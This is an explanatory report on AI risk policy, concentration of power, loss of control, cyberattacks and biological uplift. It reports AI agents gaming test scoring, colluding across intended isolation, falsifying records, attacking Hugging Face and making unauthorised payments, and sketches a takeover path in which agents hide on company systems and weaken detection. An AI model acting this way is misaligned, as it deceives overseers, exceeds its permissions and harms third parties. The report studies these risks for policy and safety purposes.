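Concentration of power isn't one of the four, but developers must also look for other risks that their models could pose to society. An appendix gives "risks from concentration of power" as one of many examples, alongside risks to privacy and the environment. The developer then decides whether the risk is *systemic*. To qualify, it must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread widely. If the developer decides that it qualifies, it must analyse the risk and judge whether it is acceptable.

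The code therefore requires developers to consider concentration, but allows them to conclude that it needs no further work. They can easily justify this because the code covers risks "stemming from the model", and concentration depends largely on who owns the model. But under the code, developers are also supposed to consider whether a risk would be hard to reverse and whether a few actors could trigger it. A conscientious developer who applied those tests to a power grab would find it hard to dismiss the risk.

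The code also contains some checks on the gatekeeper. Developers must report to the EU's AI Office before they put a model on the market, and must usually let independent evaluators test it. They must also say how they will protect the model against insiders, which should help against a rogue employee, but less against a chief executive who oversees the security team. The full assessment needn't happen until shortly before release, but a company's leaders may be able to use the model months earlier.

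The experts who led the drafting of the chapter warned that gaps remained in legal protection for whistleblowers, and recommended that the AI Office set up a dedicated channel for them. The channel would be particularly useful against the laboratory head, whose colleagues might be the only people who knew about the plan.

California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. A violent coup might qualify if AI did the killing, but a monopoly or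 a gradual loss of democratic checks would not, because neither is a single incident.

Anthropic proposed a stricter American law in June 2026, under which independent testers would examine the most powerful models and the government could block dangerous ones. According to Amodei, the tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. Concentration isn't on the list, though Amodei proposes separate laws on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

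There are two good reasons to leave concentration out of such tests. First, testers can measure whether a model helps someone make a weapon, but no test of a model can show whether its owner has too much power. Second, a government that could block a model because its owner was too powerful could use that authority against its opponents. Amodei wants to limit the government to the four named risks and add protections against political favouritism. This makes concentration of power in government less likely, but leaves concentration in companies to other laws.

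Company policies are similar, except for the rules on how models should behave. Wang describes Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main policy on severe risks, as a system of capability thresholds, risk reports and executive approvals, with outside review in some cases. Anthropic's executives therefore make the most important decisions.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, requires Claude to refuse to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, even if the request comes from Anthropic. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether people gained it by a fair process, whether courts, elections and a free press still constrain it, and whether its holders act openly. These questions go well beyond legality, so they could apply to the elected leader as well as to the laboratory head. OpenAI's 2025 Model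 Spec, which describes how its models should behave, similarly ruled out using them for mass surveillance or to erode participation in civic life.

These rules are valuable because they apply to powerful users as well as small ones, but they mainly restrict what people can ask a model to do. They don't stop a company from becoming dominant by selling a model that follows every rule, and that company can rewrite the rules.

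### What the largest companies acknowledge

Most large companies don't mention concentration. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) studied the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value and another 100 chosen at random from the next 900. They searched 539 public documents, including an annual report from every company, for any acknowledgement of the 24 risks in MIT's repository. An AI model classified the relevant passages and people checked the results.

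| Risk | Share of the 100 largest companies that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% |
| Fraud and scams | 29% |
| Loss of human agency | 4% |
| AI misalignment | 2% |
| Power centralization | 0% |

None of the other 100 companies acknowledged power centralization either, even though a single sentence about AI making its owners richer at everyone else's expense might have counted. The 100 largest companies included 13 developers of general-purpose AI, such as Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba. Eleven of them acknowledged discrimination and two acknowledged misalignment. The experts in the related survey had rated power centralization among the five risks likely to do the most severe harm by 2030.

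The study measured only what companies write. A company might have strong internal checks on its leaders without describing them, or it might acknowledge a risk and do nothing about it. Saeri and colleagues collected most of the documents in early 2026, so some companies may have changed their position since. Because the study sampled only listed companies, it left out OpenAI and Anthropic, whose chief executives have both publicly warned about concentration.

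Saeri and colleagues note that companies tend to disclose risks to their own finances and neglect risks to other people. This could explain much of the pattern. A cyberattack or a discrimination lawsuit would cost a company money, whereas dominating its market would probably make it richer. A company also has little to gain from telling competition regulators that it might become too powerful. Companies are therefore unlikely to disclose much about concentration unless regulators ask about it specifically.

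## How is concentration related to loss of control?

An AI-enabled coup and an AI takeover could look almost the same until the end. In both, AI systems overpower the institutions that run a country, but in a coup they hand power to the people who gave the orders instead of keeping it. Obedient AI would make a takeover less likely, but it could make a coup easier.

### Two threats in three steps

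When Davidson and colleagues published their report on coups in April 2025, Davidson set the two threats side by side:

| Step | AI takeover | AI-enabled coup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People develop superhuman AI | People develop superhuman AI |
| 2 | The AI is misaligned and seeks power | A small group controls the AI |
| 3 | The AI seizes power for itself | The AI seizes power for the group |

Concentration and loss of control both require AI that beats human experts at skills such as strategy and hacking. Both become more likely if AI runs the armed forces, or if one developer is so far ahead that outsiders can't understand its systems. A hidden aim is hard to find whether it arose by accident during training or someone planted it as a secret loyalty. Many precautions therefore help against both, such as inspecting models for hidden aims, monitoring what AI does inside the company that built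 it, and preventing insiders from tampering with training.

The threats differ most at the second step. Developers don't want misaligned AI, and their leaders would lose power along with everyone else if it took over, but those leaders might gain from a coup. A chief executive who can shut down all of a company's AI systems with one command would presumably do so if the systems started seizing power for themselves, but not if they were seizing it for the chief executive. In that case, the command is useless unless someone else can give it too.

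The third step determines who ends up in charge. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales distinguishes three things that might happen to people. *Domination* means someone has illegitimate power over them. *Incapacitation* means they can no longer build a decent life, for example because they can't get food or shelter. *Disenfranchisement* means humanity as a whole loses its influence over the direction of civilisation.

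A dictator who came to power in a coup would dominate nearly everyone and might incapacitate many. But the dictator is human, so humanity would not be disenfranchised in Bales's sense. An AI that took over could dominate, incapacitate and disenfranchise humanity. An ordinary citizen with no say in either case might find the difference hard to notice. Bales thinks that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI, and that the case for expecting AI to gain that much power is speculative.

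### What if alignment succeeds?

The philosopher Simon Friederich argues that solving alignment would create a danger of its own. If AI surpassed people at almost every intellectual task and always tried to do what its operators wanted, its abilities would effectively be theirs. If nobody else had comparable AI, the operators would have nearly absolute power, which Friederich thinks could far exceed the power that nuclear weapons give today. They could defeat foreign armies, or watch a whole population closely enough to stop any resistance.

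The first operators might use this power well, but they could change their minds, or someone worse could replace them. Friederich therefore thinks serious and lasting abuse is probable in the long run, and perhaps inevitable.

He uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between a *transition risk*, which arises while the world moves from one situation to another, and a *state risk*, which lasts as long as a situation does. Misaligned AI is mainly a transition risk, because the danger almost disappears once developers know how to align AI and do so, whereas aligned AI is mainly a state risk, because someone could abuse it at any time.

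Suppose the first superhuman AI has a 20% chance of taking over and, if it doesn't, there is a 1% chance each year that someone uses aligned AI to seize power permanently. The chance of a seizure within *n* years is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which passes 20% after 23 years and reaches 63% after a century. But if better laws and institutions halved the yearly risk every decade, the total chance of a seizure would never exceed about 14%. Friederich's conclusion depends on whether societies can keep reducing the risk.

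Friederich doubts that ordinary laws could do this. A law might let only elected leaders use the most powerful AI, and only for certain purposes. But if a leader broke the law, AI loyal to the leader would not object, like a police force that put the president's wishes above the constitution. Several countries with equally good AI might restrain one another, but he doubts the balance would be stable, and it wouldn't protect people from their own rulers.

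His tentative solution is to build AI that isn't aligned with any particular person. It would help people and respect their rights, but resist anyone who tried to monopolise it. He models it partly on a constitutional court, which serves a country without taking orders from its government.

AI that can refuse its operators would protect people from a would-be dictator, but people would have less control over it. It could also refuse its operators when they are right. If its designers had given it bad values, people might be unable to correct the mistake.

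A compromise would be AI that refuses to help anyone seize power but lets people switch it off or retrain it. Anthropic's constitution for Claude already rules out such help. But anyone who can retrain the AI can also train it to stop refusing, so the compromise works only if retraining requires the agreement of several people who are unlikely to conspire with each other.

### Could anyone own a superintelligence?

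Some people think it is too early to worry about who will own superintelligence, because nobody will be able to control it. They may accept that governments can already use AI for surveillance and that AI could make its owners very rich, but they doubt that a few people could build superintelligence and then use it to rule forever.

Suppose the owner of a superintelligence orders it to make their country the richest in the world. The order doesn't specify whether the AI may flood inhabited valleys to generate electricity, or bankrupt neighbouring countries. If the AI follows the order literally, the result may horrify the owner, so it has to work out what the owner really wants.

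This is difficult because the owner has never thought about most of these choices, and some of their wishes conflict. The AI could ask, but the answers might depend on how it phrased the questions. A superintelligence would know this and could steer the owner towards whatever was easiest to provide, so the owner might approve every decision while the AI in effect made them.

On this view, AI that served one person would need to understand that person's values deeply and have a lasting concern for them. Developers don't know how to build such AI. Someone who tried to build a loyal superintelligence would therefore probably lose everything along with everyone else. This makes alignment the urgent problem, and the question of whom to align AI with can wait.

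The argument gives good reason to think that making AI serve its owner gets harder as AI gets more powerful, but it doesn't show that work on preventing concentration of power can wait. If researchers solved alignment, someone might use the solution to seize power soon afterwards, leaving little time to set up checks. A plotter might also succeed with AI that is only roughly obedient, because taking over a government is a much narrower task than shaping the whole future.

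Dangerous concentration may not require superintelligence. A dictatorship might last indefinitely with mass surveillance, weapons that don't need soldiers, and AI that does much of the work of the security services. This could require weaker AI than killing or disempowering everyone on Earth would. If so, the danger from concentration could come before the danger from loss of control.

That reply is most convincing for governments that are already in power. Someone who had to overcome an army first would need much stronger AI. A regime with weaker AI would still depend on the engineers who maintained the AI, as Gunitsky argues.

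### Plotters who have to trust their AI

Someone who uses AI to seize power may make it easier for the AI to take power for itself. Most of a plotter's colleagues would oppose a coup, so the plotter has to stop them from seeing what the AI is doing. But those colleagues are also the people most likely to notice if the AI is misaligned. The plotter may also have to give the AI control of weapons and train it to deceive people. If the plotter is wrong about its loyalty, the AI will be armed and unsupervised.

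If AI took over a country and then obeyed the new ruler, that would be some evidence, but not proof, that it was aligned with the ruler. A misaligned AI might keep a human leader for as long as the leader was useful, perhaps because foreign governments would negotiate with a president but not with an AI. The leader might wrongly believe that the coup had put them in control.

Control could also pass to AI after a successful coup. Friederich describes a dictator who gives obedient AI more and more freedom to deal with threats, because it does so better than the dictator can. Eventually the dictator may be unable to take that power back.

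Some futures involve both a coup and an AI takeover, so adding the two probabilities would count those futures twice. Preventing coups would also prevent some takeovers. But some measures against coups could backfire. Giving AI more freedom to resist its operators might make a takeover easier. A president who feared a plot at an AI company might put a loyal ally in charge of it, which would concentrate power in the president's hands.

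### Losing influence without a plot

People could also lose control of society without anyone, human or AI, trying to seize it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well because people influence them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and because they depend on human work and thought, so they can't neglect people entirely. If AI did most of the work and thinking, both kinds of influence would weaken.

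Suppose ten shipping companies use AI to choose their routes and suppliers. One of them requires a manager to approve each decision, which takes a day. Its competitors decide in seconds and charge less, so it has to drop the requirement or go out of business. The managers lose influence even though nobody intended that. As people come to expect AI to do such jobs, fewer train for them, and after a decade it may be hard to find anyone who could take over from the AI.

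Consumers could lose influence too. Their spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, so companies have a strong reason to sell what people want. If most people lost their wages and had no other income to replace them, companies would do better by selling to one another. A growing part of the economy might then supply AI systems with chips and electricity.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, *relative disempowerment*, in which people may get richer through investments or government payments but make a shrinking share of the decisions. This could be hard to notice because the economy would seem to be thriving. In the more severe outcome, *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to afford necessities, perhaps because businesses run by AI outbid them for land and energy.

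Governments could intervene, for example by limiting automation. But companies that profited from replacing workers could spend some of that money on lobbying and changing public opinion. If they succeeded, they would have even more to spend. Kulveit and colleagues think that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

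It is unclear whether gradual disempowerment counts as loss of control. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies it under "gradual loss of control" and describes it as unintentional. Gradual disempowerment is close to what Bengio and colleagues call passive loss of control, but it isn't loss of control in the narrower sense, because every AI system could be doing exactly what its user asked.

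Gradual disempowerment is also distinct from concentration. It could happen in a world with thousands of equally capable AI developers, and fierce competition between them might speed it up. It could lead to concentration if a few owners kept the profits and the influence that came with them, or it could leave AI systems making the important decisions, with no human really in charge. Breaking up the largest AI companies would not necessarily stop it.

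*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose influence. This is a weakness because the disruption might interrupt the progress. If tens of millions of people lost their jobs, they could vote to restrict automation while their votes still mattered. Falling wages could also leave companies with too few customers to pay for better AI. Gradual disempowerment is most plausible if the losses come slowly enough, or with enough compensation, that people don't react in time.

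### The attack on Hugging Face

Evidence about AI acting outside its instructions is now much better. In July 2026, *AI agents*, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the findings from six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

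OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a test of hacking skills called ExploitGym. It intended to isolate them from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate. In less than a week these agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

Many of these agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be broken into in the way the test requires. The agents looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. But they believed the scoring program would also check how they had got the answer, so they spent the next few days trying to fool a check that OpenAI had never set up. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scoring.

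The agents organised themselves on a large scale. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, and some of those agents passed work on. Some agents took part in experiments that could make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the rest. Agents had created false entries in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 records the investigators studied, though all the false entries they found were small tests.

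The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. More than 90% of those that had been in contact with other agents for several hours joined in anyway. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a version of the report posted on the forum LessWrong, quotes one agent that called the activity malicious and decided not to take part.

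About 95% of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, but OpenAI had switched off some of its protections against hacking for the test. The attack on Hugging Face ended by July 13, when the platform cut off the agents' access. OpenAI reported that agents also compromised parts of its own systems over the following week.

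### Other incidents

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published details of 19 incidents in which its models misbehaved. Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. In one, a model downloaded 24 years of data about hospital beds from a government website that had blocked its request. Another model made an unauthorised payment from a cryptocurrency wallet, after reasoning that it could use the wallet because it had found the details in public. Later it reasoned that the money was "effectively abandoned". In October, a model assigned to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports.

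Anthropic has had similar problems. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's own documents and three from an OpenAI blog post. Thirteen of the Anthropic incidents involved a preview of Mythos. The totals depend on how much each company publishes, so they don't show whose models behave worse. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that Anthropic's models also escaped from a test environment. The companies blamed much of the behaviour on small operational mistakes and on tasks that were too hard or impossible.

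Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, suspects that OpenAI's training rewarded cheating. If a scoring program doesn't detect a model's cheating, it gives the model a good score, and training then makes the model more likely to cheat again. Forlini gives a possible example from the hospital case, where the automated grader didn't consistently flag the model's behaviour as a problem.

OpenAI says it has since improved its grading, extended its monitoring and blocked models from using the live internet during training and tests. The better grading may matter most in the long run, because the other measures restrict models without changing what they try to do.

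### How close is this to an AI takeover?

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) calls the attack a major warning. She writes that it feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover compared with the cheating publicly known six months earlier, which typically involved a single agent altering a test or looking up the answers.

Cotra describes how a takeover might begin inside an AI company. A group of agents secretly keeps itself running on the company's computers and weakens the systems that should detect it. It recruits newer, more capable models as the company builds them. The company gives AI more and more of its work, until the group controls both the company and the development of future AI. If governments and armed forces depend on that company's AI by then, the group may be able to seize power from them too. In August 2026, Cotra thought leading models would probably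 be capable of the first of these steps within six months.

Her "halfway" is only an impression, and the later steps would be much harder than the first. The agents in July were trying to pass a test and don't seem to have wanted money, weapons or lasting influence. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the investigation, writes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They falsified records to fool the scoring program. Bengio and colleagues count something as loss of control only if there is no clear path to regaining control, so the attack on Hugging Face doesn't meet their definition.

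But the incident weakens some reasons for thinking a takeover is far-fetched. Nobody designed the agents to work together in this way, but hundreds of them did so for days. They also did things they recognised as wrong for something as trivial as a test score, so a company can't assume they would behave well when more was at stake. Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, because that was outside the scope they had agreed with OpenAI.

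The agents in this incident pursued their own plan against their developer's wishes, so anyone who relied on similar AI to take over a country would be taking an enormous risk, at least until alignment improved. The incident might still encourage a plotter, because it showed that hundreds of AI agents could organise a complicated attack without human staff.

### Depending on a few developers

In Cotra's scenario, concentration makes an AI takeover easier. If most ministries and military units used AI from one company, AI agents that captured the company could reach all of them. The government might also be slow to switch the AI off, because it couldn't function without it. A second supplier would help only if its models didn't fail in the same way. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic suggest its models might fail in the same way, since the two companies blamed similar causes.

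Outsiders also depend on developers to tell them what has gone wrong. Fortune (2026) reports that, starting in mid-May 2026, OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language wiki about programming, which they used to share tips on cheating in tests. The public learned about this in September because outside researchers documented it. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that OpenAI had known for weeks but chose not to disclose the incident because it was similar to others the company had already disclosed.

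Wijk and colleagues had unusually good access, but OpenAI set the terms. It chose the dates they could investigate and could remove any non-public information from their report. They couldn't run the main model involved. There was far too much material for them to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, even though copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They didn't catch it lying, but they couldn't rule it out. They also acknowledge that concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

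OpenAI judges whether it has followed its own safety rules. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026), experts argue that OpenAI's models may have reached the risk level at which its policy required it to pause their development temporarily.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to investigate the causes of serious incidents, which could take weeks or months and would require deep access to the developer's systems. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the report suggests giving investigators the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, by law if companies won't agree to it. This would make the public less dependent on a developer's honesty. But a government that relied on the developer's AI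 would still need a way to manage without it if investigators found it unsafe.

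## How strong is the evidence on cyberattacks, bioterrorism and deepfakes?

People already use AI to break into computers, defraud companies and make sexual images of others without their consent. Nobody has publicly documented a biological attack that relied on AI, so the evidence on that threat comes mostly from experiments. The threats also differ in who can carry them out. Almost anyone can make a deepfake, but in spring 2026 only a few companies and their chosen customers had the best AI for finding flaws in software.

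### What AI adds to hacking

An attacker who can't guess or steal a password usually has to find a flaw in the target's software and then write an *exploit*, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. Writing the exploit is often harder than finding the flaw, because many flaws do nothing worse than crash a program.

Anthropic's Mythos Preview was much better at the second step than an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test using flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times. In another test, on about a thousand open-source projects, the researchers graded the damage from one (a simple crash) to five (complete control over what the program does next). Opus 4.6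 reached level three once and never went higher, while Mythos Preview reached level five on ten fully updated programs.

The model also helped non-experts. Engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked it to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete exploit the next morning. This is an anecdote, not a controlled trial, but this kind of uplift matters most for misuse. Finding flaws was also cheap. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 in total and found several dozen problems, including a flaw that people had missed for 27 years.

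Carlini and most of the other researchers work for Anthropic, which benefits if people think its models are powerful. They also couldn't describe most of the flaws, because in April 2026 more than 99% of them still had no fix. But they paid outside specialists to check 198 of the model's reports, and in 89% of cases the specialists gave the flaw the same severity rating as the model had. AISI's separate tests showed a large jump in ability too.

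Other developers can probably build similar models. Carlini and colleagues attribute Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, and Anthropic didn't train it specifically for that task. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI was finishing a comparable model for a small set of companies. Opus 4.6, which anyone could use, had already found about 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source software.

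If open-weight models trailed Mythos Preview by the four to seven months that AISI estimated in July, people would have been able to download a similar model by about November 2026. The lag may be longer for exploits, since Kimi K3 did poorly on them.

### AI in real attacks

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services. Some of the ransom demands exceeded $500,000. That November, the company reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 targets and broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that AI had done 80–90% of the work. Some of Claude's output was false, such as passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results.

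In February 2026, Amazon reported that a less skilled attacker, either one person or a small group, had used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries in about five weeks. The attacker got in through weak passwords and careless settings, and moved on when a target was better protected.

None of these accounts can show exactly what the attackers could have done without AI. The Amazon case comes closest, because the company judged that an operation on that scale would previously have needed a larger and more skilled team. There may be many more cases, since AI companies can only see abuse of their own services and victims often don't disclose attacks. The attack on Hugging Face showed that AI agents can break into a well-known company's systems even when nobody has told them to.

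### The PHP flaws

In October 2026, many security specialists expected a catastrophe from flaws in PHP, the programming language that about 70% of websites run on. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) explains that researchers had found several flaws in 2024 but thought nobody could exploit them, so the flaws remained. In 2026, a different team used AI to help develop working exploits. The team told the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, and the foundation spent months quietly getting fixes to the largest web hosts before releasing them to everyone on October 21.

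Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that attackers made their first attempts on October 17, days before the patches, and that mass activity began soon after the release. On October 22, Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts. German, Dutch and Japanese officials said that none had yet worked, though banks in Japan had gone offline.

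The US government's cybersecurity agency confirmed on October 26 that some attacks had succeeded, but Alspach (2026, *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation*) found no sign of the mass attacks that people had feared. By October 29, the security company GreyNoise had counted at least six successful attacks, according to Greig (2026, *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*).

The most serious known campaign probably came from China. Dream, an Israeli security company, found that the attackers started with about 19,000 firewalls around the world and narrowed them down to 240 in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Greig reports that they broke into 24. They only left themselves a way back into 22 of these. They concentrated on the other two, which seemed to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government, and stole passwords and a list of its users.

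The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) reports that the attackers had installed Claude Code and a hacking tool set up to use the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi, and that the style of their nearly 40 scripts suggested AI had helped write them. They probably used AI, but they also seem to have been skilled and well prepared, and might have succeeded without it. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) describes another attack, on a European government body, in which intruders reached password data and left signs that they had used AI agents.

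In December, *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) asked whether the alarm had been an overreaction. The absence of mass attacks doesn't settle this, because the alarm may have prevented them by persuading people to install the fixes. Whittaker credits the secrecy before the release, but also luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit.

A flaw in WordPress, a popular program for running websites, turned out worse. WordPress released a fix on July 17, 2026. *wp2shell in the Wild*, by the security company ELLIO, reports that attackers had worked out what the fix repaired by the next morning and that mass exploitation followed within 48 hours. ELLIO observed this on decoy computers, so its figures measure attempts, not damage. The attackers may or may not have used AI.

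Most attacks on PHP required an exploit tailored to the target, which slowed attackers down. That protection will weaken if AI gets better at tailoring exploits.

### Can defenders keep up?

AI helps defenders too. Anthropic argues that the abilities that make a model dangerous also make it invaluable for finding and fixing flaws. Carlini and colleagues compare AI to fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of random inputs to see what breaks. Fuzzers are now a standard way of making software safer, though people once worried that they would help attackers. The researchers expect AI to favour defenders eventually, after a period that "may be tumultuous".

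The comparison is encouraging, but defenders have to fix flaws as well as find them. Volunteers maintain much of the world's free software, and Whittaker notes that the PHP Foundation is receiving more reports of flaws but has about the same number of contributors. Website owners then have to install each fix, and many are slow to.

Suppose a million websites share a flaw, and each week half of the sites that are still vulnerable install the fix. If attackers need four weeks to write an exploit, about 62,500 sites are still vulnerable when they finish. If AI cuts that time to two days, about 820,000 sites are still vulnerable, so the attackers can reach about 13 times as many victims without finding any more flaws.

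Zhang adds that an attacker needs only one way in, while a defender has to guard them all, and that defenders may not trust AI enough to let it change important systems. He cites an early poll in which experts leaned towards the view that AI would favour attackers, at least in the short term. The evidence from 2026 supports that view only weakly, because basic precautions stopped the attacker Amazon described and the PHP fixes mostly arrived in time.

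### Biological weapons in the laboratory

The largest test of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work found no clear benefit. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading AI models with the safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work on the tasks without human help. The tasks resembled the stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence but didn't involve a dangerous virus.

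Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people succeeded that the results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or raising it 2.6-fold.

Some results suggested that AI helped a little. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Combining the data from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. But both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, and people with AI thought it was less useful at the end than they had near the start.

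The models date from mid-2025, and AI has improved a lot since then, so the trial may understate what AI can do now. It may also understate the benefit to people with more training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, suggests that someone with a basic university education in biology may gain more than a novice, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. The review also warns that experts in neighbouring fields could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge.

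### Why a test score isn't a laboratory result

AI helps much more with biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested ten people without a scientific background on written questions, and 47 people with scientific training and programming experience on longer tasks that required code. With AI, the novices were 4.16 times as accurate as people who had only the internet.

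AI can also do some of this work by itself. *ABC-Bench* (2026) found that AI agents performed about as well as human experts on tasks that combine biology and software. One model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, which then joined pieces of DNA.

Answering questions and growing cells require different skills. A test describes the problem clearly and usually has one right answer. In a laboratory, a beginner has to notice that something has gone wrong, work out why and have steady enough hands to fix it. Experienced biologists have never written down much of what they know, so AI can't learn it from text. The beginner also has to recognise bad advice from the AI. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the models often suggested the wrong genetic sequences and materials, and people with AI ordered the right materials no more often than people without it.

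Suppose a project has six steps and a novice has a 50% chance of completing each one. The chance of completing all six is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. If AI raises the chance to 90% on the three steps that depend on knowledge, but doesn't help with the three that depend on practical skill, the overall chance becomes 0.9³ × 0.5³, or about 9%.

This is somewhat reassuring, because the novice would still fail more than 90% of the time. But if a thousand people tried, AI would raise the expected number of successes from about 16 to about 91. The benefit of AI would also grow if robots took over the practical steps. A laboratory trial is therefore better evidence of what a novice can do today than a test score is, but a high score may be an early warning.

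### What developers have found

AI companies run their own trials, which are usually much smaller. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares several of them. In one of the most worrying, Anthropic asked people to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon, which nobody tried to carry out. People with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as people without it, and those with the smaller Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger safeguards than its earlier models had, because it couldn't rule out that the model would be dangerous without them.

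In February 2026, Anthropic also couldn't confidently rule out that Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction, according to Zhang. This isn't the same as finding that it would. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canadian legislators that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

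OpenAI had a similar problem when it released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. On a test of practical biological knowledge, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and the top models were within five points of the company's estimate for human experts. OpenAI concluded that the release could add new biological risks. But other companies' open-weight models did about as well, so withholding this one wouldn't have kept the knowledge from anyone.

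The AI developer Reflection made a similar comparison in November 2026. It tested whether its Beam model helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than Kimi K3 did. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concluded that neither model materially helped novices, but acknowledged that the sample was small and that one unusual result affected the outcome.

A company deciding whether to release a new model can reasonably compare it with what people can already download. But if every company does this, the total risk can grow without any single release looking dangerous. Ten releases that each raised the risk by 10% would multiply it by about 2.6 (1.1¹⁰).

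| Trial | Participants | Type of work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | 30 experts | Mixed weapons topics | No significant uplift |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 people | Laboratory | No evidence of uplift |
| Computer-based trial, 2026 | 57 novices | Questions and coding | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices | Laboratory | No significant difference in completing the core tasks |
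| Reflection, 2026 | Small group of novices | Written plan | No material uplift |

### How likely is a biological attack?

Biological terrorism has killed very few people so far. In the 1990s, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological attacks killed nobody. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States, and the FBI concluded that a government scientist had sent them. These cases suggest that expertise matters a great deal, so the risk could grow if AI can supply it.

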